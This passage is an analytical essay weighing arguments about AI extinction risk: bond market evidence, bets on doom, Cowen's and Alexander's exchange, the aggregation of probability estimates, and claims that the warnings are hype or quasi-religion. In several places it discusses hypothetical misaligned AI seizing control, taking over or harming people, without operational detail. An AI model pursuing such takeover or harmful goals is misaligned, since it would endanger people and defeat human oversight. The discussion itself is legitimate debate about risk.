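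Under the Ramsey rule, yields should rise if a release makes investors expect faster growth or greater danger. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. For a bond that makes a single payment after thirty years, a 0.1-point fall in yield raises the price by about 3%.

Many other things move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real release dates, and checked how often chance alone produced changes as large. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after correcting for testing many kinds of bond at once, the probability of changes that large arising by chance was about 4%. With 30 days on either side it was 13%, which is too high for most economists to count the result as a finding.

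Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by how forecasts changed afterward on Metaculus, a website where users predict when general AI will arrive. The typical forecast moved earlier after 17 of the releases and later after 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress. This pattern held when they removed any one release or controlled for other economic news, so investors were probably reacting to AI.

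What investors were thinking is much less clear. Using a simple model with *γ* at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme event by 0.098 points. (The second figure is twice the first because the Ramsey rule multiplies growth by *γ*.) An extreme event here means extinction or an economy so abundant that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. Taken literally, this would mean investors in 2022 thought an extreme event had at least a 2.93% chance each year, then came to see one as much less likely as AI improved. That is hard to believe, and it conflicts with Chow's claim that the market was not expecting such an event. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

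In another test that bears directly on extinction, they compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones due on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability alone should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio moved at longer maturities, so changing fears of extinction can't be the whole explanation.

Maresca's second model is one alternative. The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests another, that AI makes rich households richer and they save much of the gain, which pushes interest rates down. Hanno Lustig, writing with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argues that faster growth would help the US government pay its debts, so good news about AI makes its bonds safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have changed, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change. A further complication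 is that, in Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fell when companies released models that the public could not download but rose when they released models that anyone could.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. In September 2025 a Marginal Revolution post, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), answered the paper's title question with "No". The paper's July 2026 version concludes that investors take seriously the possibility of very large effects from AI. The later conclusion fits the data better, because investors who thought AI unimportant would have no reason to buy government bonds when a chatbot came out. But it leaves largely open whether they expect those effects to be good or bad.

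### Paying the pessimist in advance

A direct bet on extinction would avoid these problems of interpretation, but someone who bet that it would happen could not collect if they won. When the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers the fear of AI fanciful, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017, he therefore paid Yudkowsky in advance.

Caplan (2017) describes a bet in which he gave Yudkowsky $100 at the start. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky can spend the money before the world ends if he is right. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a later bet with Greg Colbourn on the same pattern, in which Caplan paid $250 and receives $500 if the world has not ended. Under the terms of that bet, the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the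 surface of the Earth". Caplan would therefore win even if AI had taken permanent control and left some people alive, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

Someone who valued a dollar equally at any date would take Yudkowsky's side only if he put the chance of extinction by 2030 above 50%. But the bet is also a loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. A person who would otherwise borrow at 8% should take the money whatever he thinks of AI. Caplan might have earned about as much from shares. The bet shows that both men were willing to commit themselves publicly, but it is very weak evidence of the probabilities they had in mind.

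It would also be hard to repeat with large sums. The optimist has to trust that the pessimist will still have the money in 2030, although the pessimist has good reason to spend it. If the pessimist sets aside enough to repay the debt, he gains almost nothing from being paid early.

A bet about growth is easier to settle than one about extinction. Holden Karnofsky, who has written about AI risk for years, expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but isn't sure whether that will be good or bad. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan and Karnofsky agree that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if such a change happens by the end of 2044. Whoever wins can collect unless the change is extinction.

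### Being right about growth pays better

Large investors face the same difference. Suppose one of them expects 5% growth while everyone else expects 2%. She can bet against long-term bonds. If growth speeds up, interest rates will probably rise, bond prices will fall, and she will be alive to collect the profit. Other investors who notice the same mistake will join her, so prices come to reflect what well-informed people know.

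If she thinks the market has overlooked a 3% yearly risk of extinction, the same trade makes money only if other investors become frightened before extinction happens, because she can't collect afterward. Her other option is to borrow as much as she can and spend it early, as Yudkowsky did on a small scale, but lenders want security and most people don't want to spend their last years deep in debt. The market therefore has no reliable way to correct a price that ignores extinction.

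Low interest rates are reasonable evidence that bond investors do not expect 30% growth soon, because the Ramsey rule implies an interest rate of 31% at that level of growth. Maresca's second model is a reason for some caution, because in it rates are near zero even when growth is 11%.

Smaller risks of extinction would be almost impossible to detect in interest rates, even if markets priced them perfectly. Hubinger's figure of 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, which would raise interest rates by about one percentage point. With growth at 2%, changing *γ* from 1 to 1.5 has the same effect, and economists disagree about *γ* by more than that. A risk of 1% over ten years would raise rates by only 0.1 points, roughly the size of the movements that Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 releases to detect. Yet Jones's main calculation justified heavy spending to reduce a risk of that size.

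## Does uncertainty count for or against the warnings?

Cowen's challenge about markets assumes that somebody could see a catastrophe coming. But in his best-known essay on AI, written four months after ChatGPT came out, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical new technology. He concluded that people should stop trying to settle the question of extinction by argument and go ahead with AI.

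### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Cowen's main example is the printing press. Nobody alive when Gutenberg started printing had any real idea what would follow. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also contributed to Europe's wars of religion and later spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks anyone who could rerun history would still choose to have the press.

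He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", so extinction is one distant possibility among many. He also argues that clever people talk themselves into fearing extinction because stories of destruction become more convincing the longer people argue about the future. Destroying is easier than creating, so those stories are short and easy to tell, while nobody can fully describe how a complicated society adapts.

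Cowen supports alignment research and has paid for some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, but he opposes slowing AI down. Most living Americans have known only physical safety and gradual technological change, and he expects that calm to end with or without AI. He would rather face what follows with a technology that makes intelligence cheap, helps with other existential risks and prolongs America's lead over China.

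### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had inferred "it'll be fine" from "nobody knows what will happen", which he called the safe uncertainty fallacy. He compared the situation to astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People wouldn't be comforted by having no idea what it would do.

Alexander then suggested a sounder argument that Cowen might have meant, which is that hardly anything ever threatens to kill everyone, so the estimate should stay near zero until somebody produces strong evidence. Whether this argument works depends on the reference class, the set of past cases people compare a new one to. Of about a hundred major inventions since farming began, none has wiped out humanity. But Alexander also counted about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species followed an earlier human-like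 one, and said the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time.

The mathematician Laplace estimated probabilities from such records by adding one to the number of times something had happened and dividing by the number of cases plus two. A hundred harmless inventions give a risk of 1/102, or about 1%. Twelve lost species out of twelve give 13/14, or about 93%. Neither class fits AI well. Inventions do not usually make plans, and some of those earlier species probably evolved into their successors instead of losing to them. So we can conclude very little from these records, though even the reassuring one gives a risk of 1% rather than zero.

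Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, so that if there were a hundred, each might get 1%. Alexander objects that anyone could then lower the estimated danger from the starship by thinking of more things the aliens might want, such as uranium for their reactor or converts to their religion. Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely, but extinction includes many scenarios, and their probabilities add up.

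Finally, Alexander considers a rule that people should treat a claim as false until someone proves it. He recalls doctors saying early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus did spread that way.

Alexander is also wrong to say that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Suppose nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone mainly with a virus, mainly with drones or mainly by starvation. Giving each 50% adds up to 150%. The answer depends on how the possibilities are divided up, which is the problem he found in Cowen's argument. Complete ignorance doesn't justify a low probability or a high one, so Alexander's estimate at the time, 33%, has to rest on arguments about AI.

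Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered Cowen almost line by line. He agrees with Cowen about nearly every other technology, and even about GPT-4, but thinks the danger from much more intelligent systems does not depend on any detailed scenario. Someone living early in the industrial revolution could have predicted that the countries that mastered industry would dominate the rest, without knowing how. Mowshowitz likewise expects much more intelligent machines to gain control of the future, even if no one can predict how.

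This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can predict anything. But machines in control would be a catastrophe only if they had goals bad for people, so Mowshowitz still needs the argument about alignment. He supports it partly by saying that most possible arrangements of matter would be worthless to humans, but companies do not choose what to build at random.

Cowen does not keep to his own agnosticism either. He predicts that AI's benefits will considerably outweigh its harms and that AI may extend American power. If nobody could foresee the effects of printing, it is hard to see how he can know this.

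### Averaging a small risk and a large one

Suppose someone has read both sides and cannot decide between two estimates of the risk over the next decade, 0.1% and 20%. If she thinks each is equally likely to be right, her overall risk is halfway between them, at about 10%. Her doubt about which figure is right has not made the risk small. The high figure dominates the average even when she gives it much less weight:

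| Weight on 20% | Weight on 0.1% | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 75% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.3% |

To get below 1%, she has to be more than 95% sure that the low figure is right. Under Jones's main calculation, spending nothing on safety would be the right choice only in the last row. Someone who calls the future radically uncertain cannot also be that sure.

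Uncertainty pulls confident pessimists down too. A person torn equally between 95% and 1% should settle on 48%.

There are two reasonable complaints about the method. The first is that it rewards extreme claims, since anybody can raise the average by announcing a large number, so there must be reasons for giving a figure half the weight. The second is that simple averaging may not be the best way to combine two people's opinions. Some forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme high figures less influence. For 0.1% and 20%, that gives 1.6% instead of 10%. Simple averaging is right for a person who thinks one of two accounts of the world is true and doesn't know which. Both methods give an answer well above the lower figure.

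An objection can make an estimate less trustworthy without making it lower. Before seeing any flips, a customer should give a coin from a bank and a coin from a joke shop the same 50% chance of landing heads, but five heads in a row should change that estimate only for the joke-shop coin. Low confidence in an estimate is a reason to revise it quickly and to look for more evidence.

Pinker's complaint about long arguments, by contrast, does lower the estimated probability of disaster. In the passage Cowen reprinted on Marginal Revolution, Pinker said that a long argument "exponentiates our ignorance with each link". Cowen jokes about nine-part arguments. If each of nine parts has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all nine are true is 13%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 0.2%. But this covers only one route to disaster, and any other route adds to the total.

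### Uncertainty about the remedy

Cowen's agnosticism is a better reason to doubt particular remedies than to dismiss the risk. A pause in AI development might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might hand the lead to a less careful country. Suppose the risk is 10%, and a pause has a 40% chance of cutting it to 5%, a 30% chance of raising it to 15% and a 30% chance of changing nothing. On average, the pause would lower the risk only to 9.5%, which may not be enough to justify delaying new medicines. Someone equally worried about AI but more confident in the pause would reach a different conclusion.

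Lind makes a practical argument of this kind. He thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the threats from AI, and he distrusts both industry self-regulation and a comprehensive new regime. In his view, "There is no 'one' AI", only tools with separate uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security. His argument is reasonable as a case against a hasty law, but weaker as a case that the law could deal with a system nobody controls, since courts mostly act after the harm.

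Halting AI development also has dangers. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of various disasters. (P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe.) They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, and of AI killing roughly a billion people by then at under 5%. If both figures describe disasters of about the same size, at least 3.5 percentage points come from other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war. AI that helped prevent those would save lives, as Cowen says.

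Cowen anticipates being asked whether anyone would board a plane without knowing that it could land, and answers that people are leaving the ground anyway. Mowshowitz would use the time to build a safer plane. He accepts that racing could still be right if, say, the risk were 50% with America ahead and 75% with China ahead. The reason to race would be that 50% is lower than 75%, and it would still be a mistake to treat the 50% as unknown and therefore close to zero.

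### "Moods with decimal points"

In November 2026 Pinker dismissed Alexander's odds of extinction as "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. Pinker noted that Alexander's range of one in five to one in three makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He had already argued in *Enlightenment Now* that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a probability for a rare event in a complex system is only "a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence".

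Other critics worry about how the public hears these numbers. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) says the figure adds authority to an otherwise wild claim. Such numbers are easily distorted, even in her own article, which correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate as more than 10% within a decade, then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

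People also give probabilities for different events. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who puts the chance of a very broad outcome, which includes wars and collateral damage, at "maybe 20%" within a year. Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

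| Source of the estimate | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 2036 | Over 10% |
| Alexander | AI causes human extinction | None given | 20% to 33% |
| Shlegeris | Misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Late 2027 | Maybe 20% |
| Over half of surveyed AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | At least 10% |
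| AI forecasters in Harford's column | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| The same forecasters | The same | 2050 | Under 5% |

The six figures don't all estimate the same quantity. Shlegeris's event, for example, could happen in a war that most people survive. But the last two rows do conflict with Hubinger's estimate. AI can't kill everyone without killing a billion people, so if the forecasters are right about 2050, Hubinger's figure for 2036 is too high.

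Pinker is right that these probabilities are judgements, not measurements. That lowers confidence in Alexander's figure, but it does not show that the true risk is smaller. Pinker's belief that the risk is low is also a judgement that nobody can check by replaying history. Avoiding numbers does not help either. Alexander asked whether Cowen's "distant possibility" meant 33%, 5% or 1%, because the phrase could cover any of them and they would call for very different policies.

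The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who works on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, found that many experts protect themselves with vague forecasts. His solution, as Harford explains, was to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction, so the project also covers losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can observe and may be able to learn from about larger risks. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly that skill fades on less ordinary ones. Extinction is an extreme example of a less ordinary question.

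Harford has a more basic doubt about whether trading such numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation. He tells of a computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave too little thought to whether customers would want mainframes or laptops. The forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still useless. Similarly, even if we knew the correct p(doom), we would not know whether to fear a rogue agent or a slow loss of control, which need different defences.

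### Earlier prophecies of doom

Covid killed at least seven million people, so the phrase "the new Covid panic" in Lind's headline about AI extinction supports his warning about rushed rules much better than it supports the idea that there was nothing to fear. The headline relied on readers remembering the alarm over Covid as excessive. Alexander had used the same pandemic to show the harm in waiting for proof.

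In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) lists earlier predictions of catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, H. G. Wells thought the end of everything we call life was close and unavoidable. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau said the world was moving toward nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller thinks fear of AI continues this tradition. In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) also cites Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s.

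These forecasts were wrong, but a predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Chemists warned in the 1970s that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is recovering. Someone who looked only at the outcome would count that warning as a failure. Ehrlich's warning did fail, since food production grew faster than population, largely because of crop research that had begun long before his book.

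Nuclear war is harder to classify. Mueller takes its absence as a sign that the international system was stable all along. Yet he approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If fear helped people decide to do that, the warnings did some good. Morgenthau said nothing could be done, so he was wrong in either case.

The record of failed prophecies should make people treat alarm as weaker evidence. Someone who fears AI mainly because experts sound frightened ought to lower her estimate of the risk after reading Mueller's list. She has much less reason to if she was persuaded by the argument about goals and training, because nothing on the list bears on how companies train AI.

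Mueller also complains that today's pessimists have protected themselves from being proved wrong. If everyone is still alive in ten years, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction can say they were 90% right. He is correct that survival would hardly count against them, but it would hardly support his own view either. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a risk of 10% and a risk of 0.1%. After a decade without extinction, her weight on the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 47%. If the higher figure were 95% instead, its weight should fall from 50% to about 5%, so survival would discredit that forecast much more.

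Nobody could survive to record a correct forecast of total extinction, so the record of such forecasts would look just as bad even if the past risks had been fairly large and humanity had been lucky. Most of Mueller's examples don't have this problem, because many people would have lived through a ruined Europe or a famine and could have recorded that the forecast was correct.

### Asking for a formal model

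Cowen has also asked for the case to be presented as a formal, peer-reviewed model. The request is fair, because modelers have to state their assumptions, and critics can then dispute specific ones. Parts of the argument now exist in that form. Turner's theorem about power-seeking passed peer review at a leading AI conference in 2021, and Jones published his comparison of growth and extinction in an economics journal.

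But neither produces a probability of extinction. Gans's paper-clip model comes closest to a formal argument against alarm, and he says himself that it isn't conclusive. So the demand applies to reassuring claims too.

The lack of a model lowers the probability only if a sound argument should have produced one by now. Nobody has data on superintelligent systems, so modellers have to guess at the most important inputs. Recht warns that a model can also make guesses look more reliable than they are. *The Limits to Growth* backed fears of overpopulation with a computer simulation called World3, and he thinks its charts and numbers made those fears seem more objective than they were.

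Sebastian Benthall, who develops software for simulating groups of interacting agents, makes the more modest request that the risk be specified better. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) starts from a standard formula in which risk is hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The exposure is everyone alive and perhaps their descendants. He finds the other two terms badly specified. "AI" is too vague to be a hazard, and even Newport's description of unsupervised agents with dangerous tools doesn't say how long they run or what tools they have. If the fear is an engineered virus, the virus is the direct hazard, and people who study disease know more about it than people who test language models.

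Benthall suspects that AI might only make such a virus arrive sooner. In that case, he argues, better public health institutions matter whether or not AI designs it. An earlier arrival could still be decisive if the defences are not ready. He also wants researchers to study who would pay the running costs of a machine that tries to dominate people by itself, and how easily people could cut off its power and supply of parts.

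His formula shows why a single p(doom) can hide a disagreement. One person may think there is a 50% chance that a dangerous system tries to take control and a 20% chance that such an attempt succeeds. Another may put the chance of an attempt at 10% and be certain that it would succeed. Both arrive at a 10% risk, but the first has good reason to invest in defences, while the second would see no point in them and would try to stop anyone from building the system.

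## Are the warnings a sales pitch or a substitute religion?

Some critics focus on why people expect an AI catastrophe and spend little time on how likely one is. If they can explain the fear without mentioning any real danger, they see little reason to take it seriously. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it discredits a belief by explaining why people hold it, without showing that it is false. One popular explanation is that companies profit from the fear. Another is that the fear gives secular people something like a religion.

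### How a company could profit from doom

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), also published as *The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026), the writer Richard Seymour argues that the warnings help sell AI. He calls them "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". On this view, warning that a machine could end civilisation also advertises how powerful it is. Seymour adds that the warnings haven't hurt Anthropic, which internal reports suggest is worth $965 billion. The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

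Critics allege two other motives. One is to draw press coverage away from the damage AI already does. The other is regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the officials who are supposed to regulate them. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of American airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, considers regulatory capture a more immediate danger than killer machines. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, alleges both hype and an attempt to influence regulation.

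People often mention the three motives together, but they should lead companies to behave differently:

| Alleged motive | How a company gains | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | Customers and investors think the product is powerful | Companies advertise the danger, and those that deny it do worse |
| Diversion | Present harms get less attention | Executives take up the subject once they have harms to hide |
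| Regulatory capture | Costly rules keep out smaller rivals | Large companies support binding rules |

Two other well-known critics are less cynical. Ball thinks the industry exploited old tales about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, but that these men now seem to believe the myth. Newport rejects profit as an explanation outright. He accuses the companies of "acting outside market interest", since he thinks they could drop their most dangerous projects at almost no cost. Even Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere.

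### Alexander's three replies

In October 2026 Alexander called the stories about hype, diversion and capture "clearly false". His first reason is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried as company staff. He cites Grace and colleagues' survey of mostly academic researchers, and the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Two, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn of catastrophe, while the third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Some people have also risked a lot of money to warn about AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

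This is good evidence that people don't need a company salary to be afraid of AI, but weaker evidence that they reached their views independently. Hinton, for example, had spent ten years at Google. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Elites Against Extinction*, billionaires were "quietly bankrolling existential risk research". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded such research and was also an early investor in Anthropic.

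Alexander's second reason is that the executives were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, debated the risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he was not working in the technology industry. The record of that debate runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

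Sam Altman's early record is similar. He wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Neither man could have invented the fear to sell a product that did not exist, or to hide harms his company had not yet caused. But the fear helped create the companies. As Seymour points out, part of the case for founding OpenAI was that somebody responsible had to compete with Google's DeepMind.

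Altman's later statements don't fit the hype theory well. By November 2023, when he had a popular product to sell, he was saying he didn't think humanity would go extinct. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found that customers and regulators prefer good news.

### Would the plot work?

Alexander's third reason is that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb". Some evidence supports the view that the warnings are a sales pitch. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, July 2026) reported on a commercial in which Anthropic made a point of asking hard questions about AI. But Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found that they promoted efficiency and empowerment, as one would expect if companies think usefulness sells better than danger.

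Companies whose leaders dismiss the danger have also done very well. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos called them overhyped. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven. In the two years after ChatGPT came out, Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. Nvidia sells chips, so it isn't a perfect comparison, but a company doesn't need to predict catastrophe to attract investors.

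The warnings can also hurt the companies that make them. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses them to make an obvious argument against the companies. Gary Marcus has called for a boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products, and Sanders wants to pause AI development by law. A company might still decide that the publicity is worth the backlash. But anyone who treats a company's high valuation as proof that its warnings are marketing has to explain why so many of its competitors took the opposite approach.

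The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because even sensible safety rules can help large companies. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company that earns $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its income on them, while one that earns $40 million would spend half. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big companies don't need to capture regulators if the regulations were their idea. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI more concentrated and less transparent, which could be true even if everyone involved has good motives.

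The companies' record on regulation is mixed. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety rules on the largest models, though a company trying to shut out small rivals should have supported it. But in September 2026, Amodei asked for government regulation, common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called his proposals "relatively toothless". Weak rules would help a company's image but do little to exclude competitors, so Legum's complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture.

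AI companies may not need apocalyptic warnings to influence governments. Elettra Bietti and Anne Bellon argue that these companies can shape the law because they control information and digital infrastructure on which officials depend (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture*, 2026).

### Sincere and profitable at once

Alexander shows that most of the warnings are sincere, but a sincere belief can also be good for business, so money may still affect how much attention the warnings get. Serazio thinks they help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

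This could happen through selection. Suppose a hundred people want to start AI companies, and investors fund the ten with the highest expectations of the technology. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to fear it, so the funded ten could be far more frightened than the other ninety, even if none of them said anything they didn't believe. Hiring works in a similar way, because someone who thinks superintelligence is nonsense probably won't apply to a company trying to build it.

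Sincere fear can also become a reason to go faster. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, thinks the head of each leading company sincerely believes the world would be safest if their own company won the race. He agrees that the usual model of regulatory capture doesn't apply, and suggests watching how much the companies spend on computing power. That spending was still growing in September 2026, despite talk of a pause.

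Alexander has defended a limited version of this reasoning. In *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), he argues that safety-minded companies need not stop on their own if others will carry on (Alexander, 2026). He would prefer a global pause, but if that fails, he wants those companies to be as far ahead as possible so that they can use their lead for alignment research before releasing anything. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that this amounts in practice to the same thing as an openly domineering plan to get there first, because both plans rely on the builders being the good guys.

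Buterin doesn't think the danger is imaginary, but he objects to what people do with their fear. The commercial argument is much stronger in this form. Someone can think Amodei is right about the risk and still distrust the conclusion that he should build the AI, because he has a great deal to gain from that conclusion.

### Machines in Silicon Valley's image

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, Ted Chiang argues that technology executives who fear AI are projecting their own business model onto it. He starts with Elon Musk's story about an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang says technology companies already behave like this, pursuing growth with no thought for the consequences. He used to find it odd that these imaginary machines could solve any problem but could never question whether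 they were doing the right thing. Then he realised that corporations already lack this kind of insight.

Earlier warnings are a problem for Chiang's explanation of where the fear came from. Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand, warned in 1863 that machines would come to rule over people. Alan Turing, who worked at a British university, said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Chiang may still be right about why the idea became so popular among rich Californians sixty years after Turing.

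Chiang's comparison also partly supports the pessimists. A corporation can poison a river even though nobody who works there wants to, because it rewards people for profits and the river doesn't appear in the accounts. If a system made up of people with consciences can behave like that, a machine trained to get high scores might too. Chiang would answer that we should start by regulating the corporations, and many AI safety researchers would agree.

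### A religion for engineers

The religion scholar Robert Geraci compared AI and religion in detail in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He studied popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to escape their bodies by copying their minds into machines. Geraci found the main themes of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in these books: unhappiness with the present world, the hope of a perfect new one, and new bodies fit to live in it. He also thought these promises helped win prestige and money for research.

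Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists, though, so Geraci's comparison fits people who expect to live forever better than people who expect AI to kill them. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres cover both groups in a 2024 paper on TESCREAL, their acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism and effective altruism. They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the same ideology produces both the dream of utopia and the fear of extinction. Newport reaches a similar view more tentatively. He guesses that companies are building agents that frighten their own staff because of a "technological salvation ideology", a term he takes from the writer Adam Becker, in which superintelligence will heal the world or destroy it.

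The programmer Maciej Cegłowski explained why such resemblances might matter in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He raised some direct objections, noting for example that the Australian army, despite its machine guns and greater intelligence, had failed to defeat a population of emus. He also made what he called the outside argument. If strangers in robes and beads invited you to their remote compound and made a case you could not refute, he said, you would be wise to leave, because you know more about cults than about the subject of their argument. Cegłowski thought that belief in superintelligence made people grandiose and let atheists believe in a god that people would build.

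Judging an argument by the people making it is sensible for someone who can't judge the argument itself, but the result depends on who those people are. In 2016 the most visible believers were a small circle with unusual habits. By 2023 they included two of the three scientists who won the Turing Award for their work on the technology itself. This doesn't prove much, since distinguished scientists have believed strange things before, but we can no longer judge the warnings by the unusual habits of the early believers.

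The comparison with religion fits badly in some ways. In most religious apocalypses the outcome is certain and the faithful are saved, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the catastrophe is avoidable and expects to die with everyone else if it happens. The reasons for changing a predicted date also differ. When Christ did not return by the spring of 1844, followers of the American preacher William Miller recalculated from the same Bible and settled on October. The AI Futures Project changes its dates when it gets new measurements of what AI can do.

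### When the origin of a belief matters

Even if belief in AI extinction risk perfectly resembled a religion, it could still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis, and he preferred a universe with no beginning. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, and most astronomers abandoned Hoyle's alternative. Lemaître's theory did resemble Genesis, but that was not evidence about the age of the universe. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) likewise tells readers to judge each predicted apocalypse on its own reasoning.

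The philosopher Guy Kahane, writing about evolution and morality in 2011, divided debunking arguments into two claims: that some process caused a belief, and that this process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. The belief's origin matters only if both claims hold. Most critics of AI fears argue for the first at length and take the second for granted.

Some invented numbers show what the second claim does. Suppose that before hearing from anyone at an AI company, you think there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. Then the staff sound the alarm. How much you should change your mind depends on how likely they were to do that if there were no serious danger:

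| Chance of alarm if the danger is serious | Chance of alarm if it isn't | Your estimate after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
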